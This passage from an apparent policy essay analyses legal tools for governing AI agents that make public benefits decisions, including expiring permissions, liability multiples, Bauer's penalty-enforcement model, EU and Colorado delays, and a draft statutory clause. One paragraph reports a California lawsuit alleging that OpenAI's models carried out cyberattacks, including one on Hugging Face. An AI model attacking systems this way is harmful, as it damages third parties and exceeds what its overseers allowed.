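*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) goes further and proposes permission that expires automatically. The deployer would file a record with an expiry date, a level of monitoring and a fallback. If the deployer used the system after that date without renewal, or failed to withdraw it after an alarm, it would breach a filed duty, and a court would not need to ask whether it had behaved reasonably. An aircraft's airworthiness certificate similarly remains valid only while the owner maintains the aircraft under the rules. The proposal puts the burden of acting on the deployer instead of an overworked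 inspector. However, a deployer could file a very generous alarm level, so the authority should approve the figures.

**Civil liability** rarely makes an offender pay for all the harm it causes. In the MiDAS settlement, only 39% of the eligible people filed claims. If the same share of the city's wrongly suspended households claimed their €700, the city would pay about €131,000 a year, much less than it saves by dismissing the officers. To bear the full €336,000 loss, it would have to pay each claimant about 2.6 times what they lost.

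Governments can also sue under general law. Blycha and colleagues describe a lawsuit California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over alleged cyberattacks by its models, including the one on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and that it made misleading statements about safety. California seeks an injunction and civil penalties. If it wins, existing law will look stronger than its critics think, although the state sued only after the incidents.

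### How large a promised penalty can be

Bauer's paper models a related problem in contract law, the size of an agreed penalty that courts will enforce. It covers sums a provider promises its customer, so it does not show how high a legislature should set fines.

In the model, customers cannot see whether the people behind an AI system would catch its errors. A provider can credibly assure them that its staff would by promising to pay if the work fails. A provider that has kept capable staff can make that promise because it will rarely have to pay, but one that has dismissed them cannot afford to. The promised sum must be large enough to compensate the customer on average, but small enough for the provider to pay and a court to enforce.

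If customers can prove 80% of failures, the sum must be at least 1/0.8 = 1.25 times the value of the work. Proof becomes harder when the program that checks the work uses the same AI model as the program that did it, since the two share mistakes. If this reduces the share of failures they can prove to 40%, the minimum sum rises to 2.5 times the value of the work.

Since a 2015 Supreme Court ruling, English courts have refused to enforce a penalty if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the customer. Bauer supposes that the customer's interest is in keeping people able to take over from the AI. In the model, courts recognise this interest only if capable providers can set themselves apart by what they promise. Providers can do that only if people expect courts to enforce large enough penalties, so the courts' decision depends partly on what people expect it to be.

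In simplified form, if people expect courts to enforce *m* times the loss, courts will next enforce

1 + *λF*(*m*)

where *F*(*m*) is the share of cases in which *m* is large enough and *λ* is the most that courts would add to plain compensation, which is 3 in Bauer's figures for England. Suppose people expect 1.5, and this is enough in 10% of cases. Courts then enforce 1.3, which is enough in even fewer cases, and the multiple falls towards 1. If people expect 2.5 and this is enough in 70% of cases, courts enforce 3.1, and the multiple rises. A value that reproduces itself is a fixed point. Bauer puts the tipping point for England at 1.77.

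The provider's ability to pay also matters. If insurers withdraw and providers can no longer afford to pay 1.77 times the loss, they stop making large promises, and courts no longer see an interest to protect. In Bauer's simulation of this, the multiple was still 1.00 thirty periods after insurance returned, though an interruption of only one period had no lasting effect. Some insurers began excluding generative AI from coverage in January 2026.

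A computer has checked the core of the proof, but the assumptions could still be false. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, calibrated the inputs from legal sources and an earlier model instead of measuring them. He knows of no court that has recognised this interest. Companies might also avoid the problem by drafting the payment as something other than a penalty. The most useful lesson for a legislature is probably that a promise to supervise is worth little if the provider cannot pay for breaking it. A statute could set the multiple and require insurance, so that neither depends on what people expect courts to do.

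### Postponed, replaced and proposed

Duties of this kind have been politically difficult to bring into force. The EU's rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III, including benefits, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect six days before that date postponed them to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices, now begin on 2 August 2028. The Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. That is a reasonable concern, but if the city launched its agent on the original date, 640 households would wrongly lose a payment during the 16-month delay.

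In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI, which required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026, then replaced the law in May 2026 before it took effect. The new version, due to apply from January 2027, gives up much of the precaution required before a decision by dropping the general duty of care and the compulsory impact assessments. It relies mostly on notices, explanations and human review, and keeps much of the protection that applies after a decision.

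Federal politicians have also tried to override, or pre-empt, state laws. Supporters argue that companies cannot follow 50 sets of rules. Opponents reply that pre-empting state laws would leave people with less protection unless a federal law replaced them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a proposal for a national framework that would pre-empt them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so this strategy depends on the courts and Congress.

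Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would instead create a federal registry of trusted agents and make agents operate like fiduciaries, who must put the interests of the people they serve first, CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* reported in June 2026. A fiduciary duty suits an agent that books a trip for its user, but it would help someone claiming benefits from a city much less, because the city's agent serves the city. A law on public decisions also has to protect people who never chose the agent.

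### The burden on small deployers

The strongest practical objection to these duties is that many of their costs are fixed. A town one twentieth the size of the city would make 50 suspensions a month, and its agent would save €50,000 a year. Reviewing 3,000 old cases to test the agent costs €30,000 in either place, which is 3% of the city's annual savings but 60% of the town's. A large company can also employ lawyers to negotiate its contracts, while the town will probably have to accept the provider's terms. Strict duties might therefore limit AI agents to organisations that can afford compliance departments.

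Exempting small deployers would be a poor solution, because a wrongful suspension can make a family miss its rent whatever the size of its town. If 50 such towns used the agent and each made two wrongful suspensions a month, 100 households a month would lose their income, more than twice as many as in the city.

Sharing the fixed costs is a better answer. If the provider tests the agent once for all 50 towns, the €30,000 comes to €600 per town. The towns could also share auditors and planted test cases. Each town would still have to check anything specific to it, such as the payslips of a large local employer, and examine its own suspensions, which takes about 17 hours a month at 20 minutes each. The provider will presumably charge more for taking on these duties, but it then has a reason to make the agent cheaper to supervise.

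A clause on these lines could read:

> The provider shall perform the duties that depend on a system's design and the deployer those that depend on its use; whoever substantially modifies a system or connects it with others has the provider's duties for the result, and no contract may transfer these duties or the liability for breaching them. The authority may inspect any system and suspend its use, and permission to use it lapses after [12] months, or when its error rate exceeds the approved limit, until the authority renews it. Anyone harmed by a breach may claim [two] times the loss, including lost income, from the provider or deployer responsible, and the court shall presume that the breach caused the harm if that party fails to produce its records. [Alternative: The authority may fine a provider or deployer up to [percentage] of its annual turnover or budget for a breach, and the general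 law shall govern claims for compensation.]
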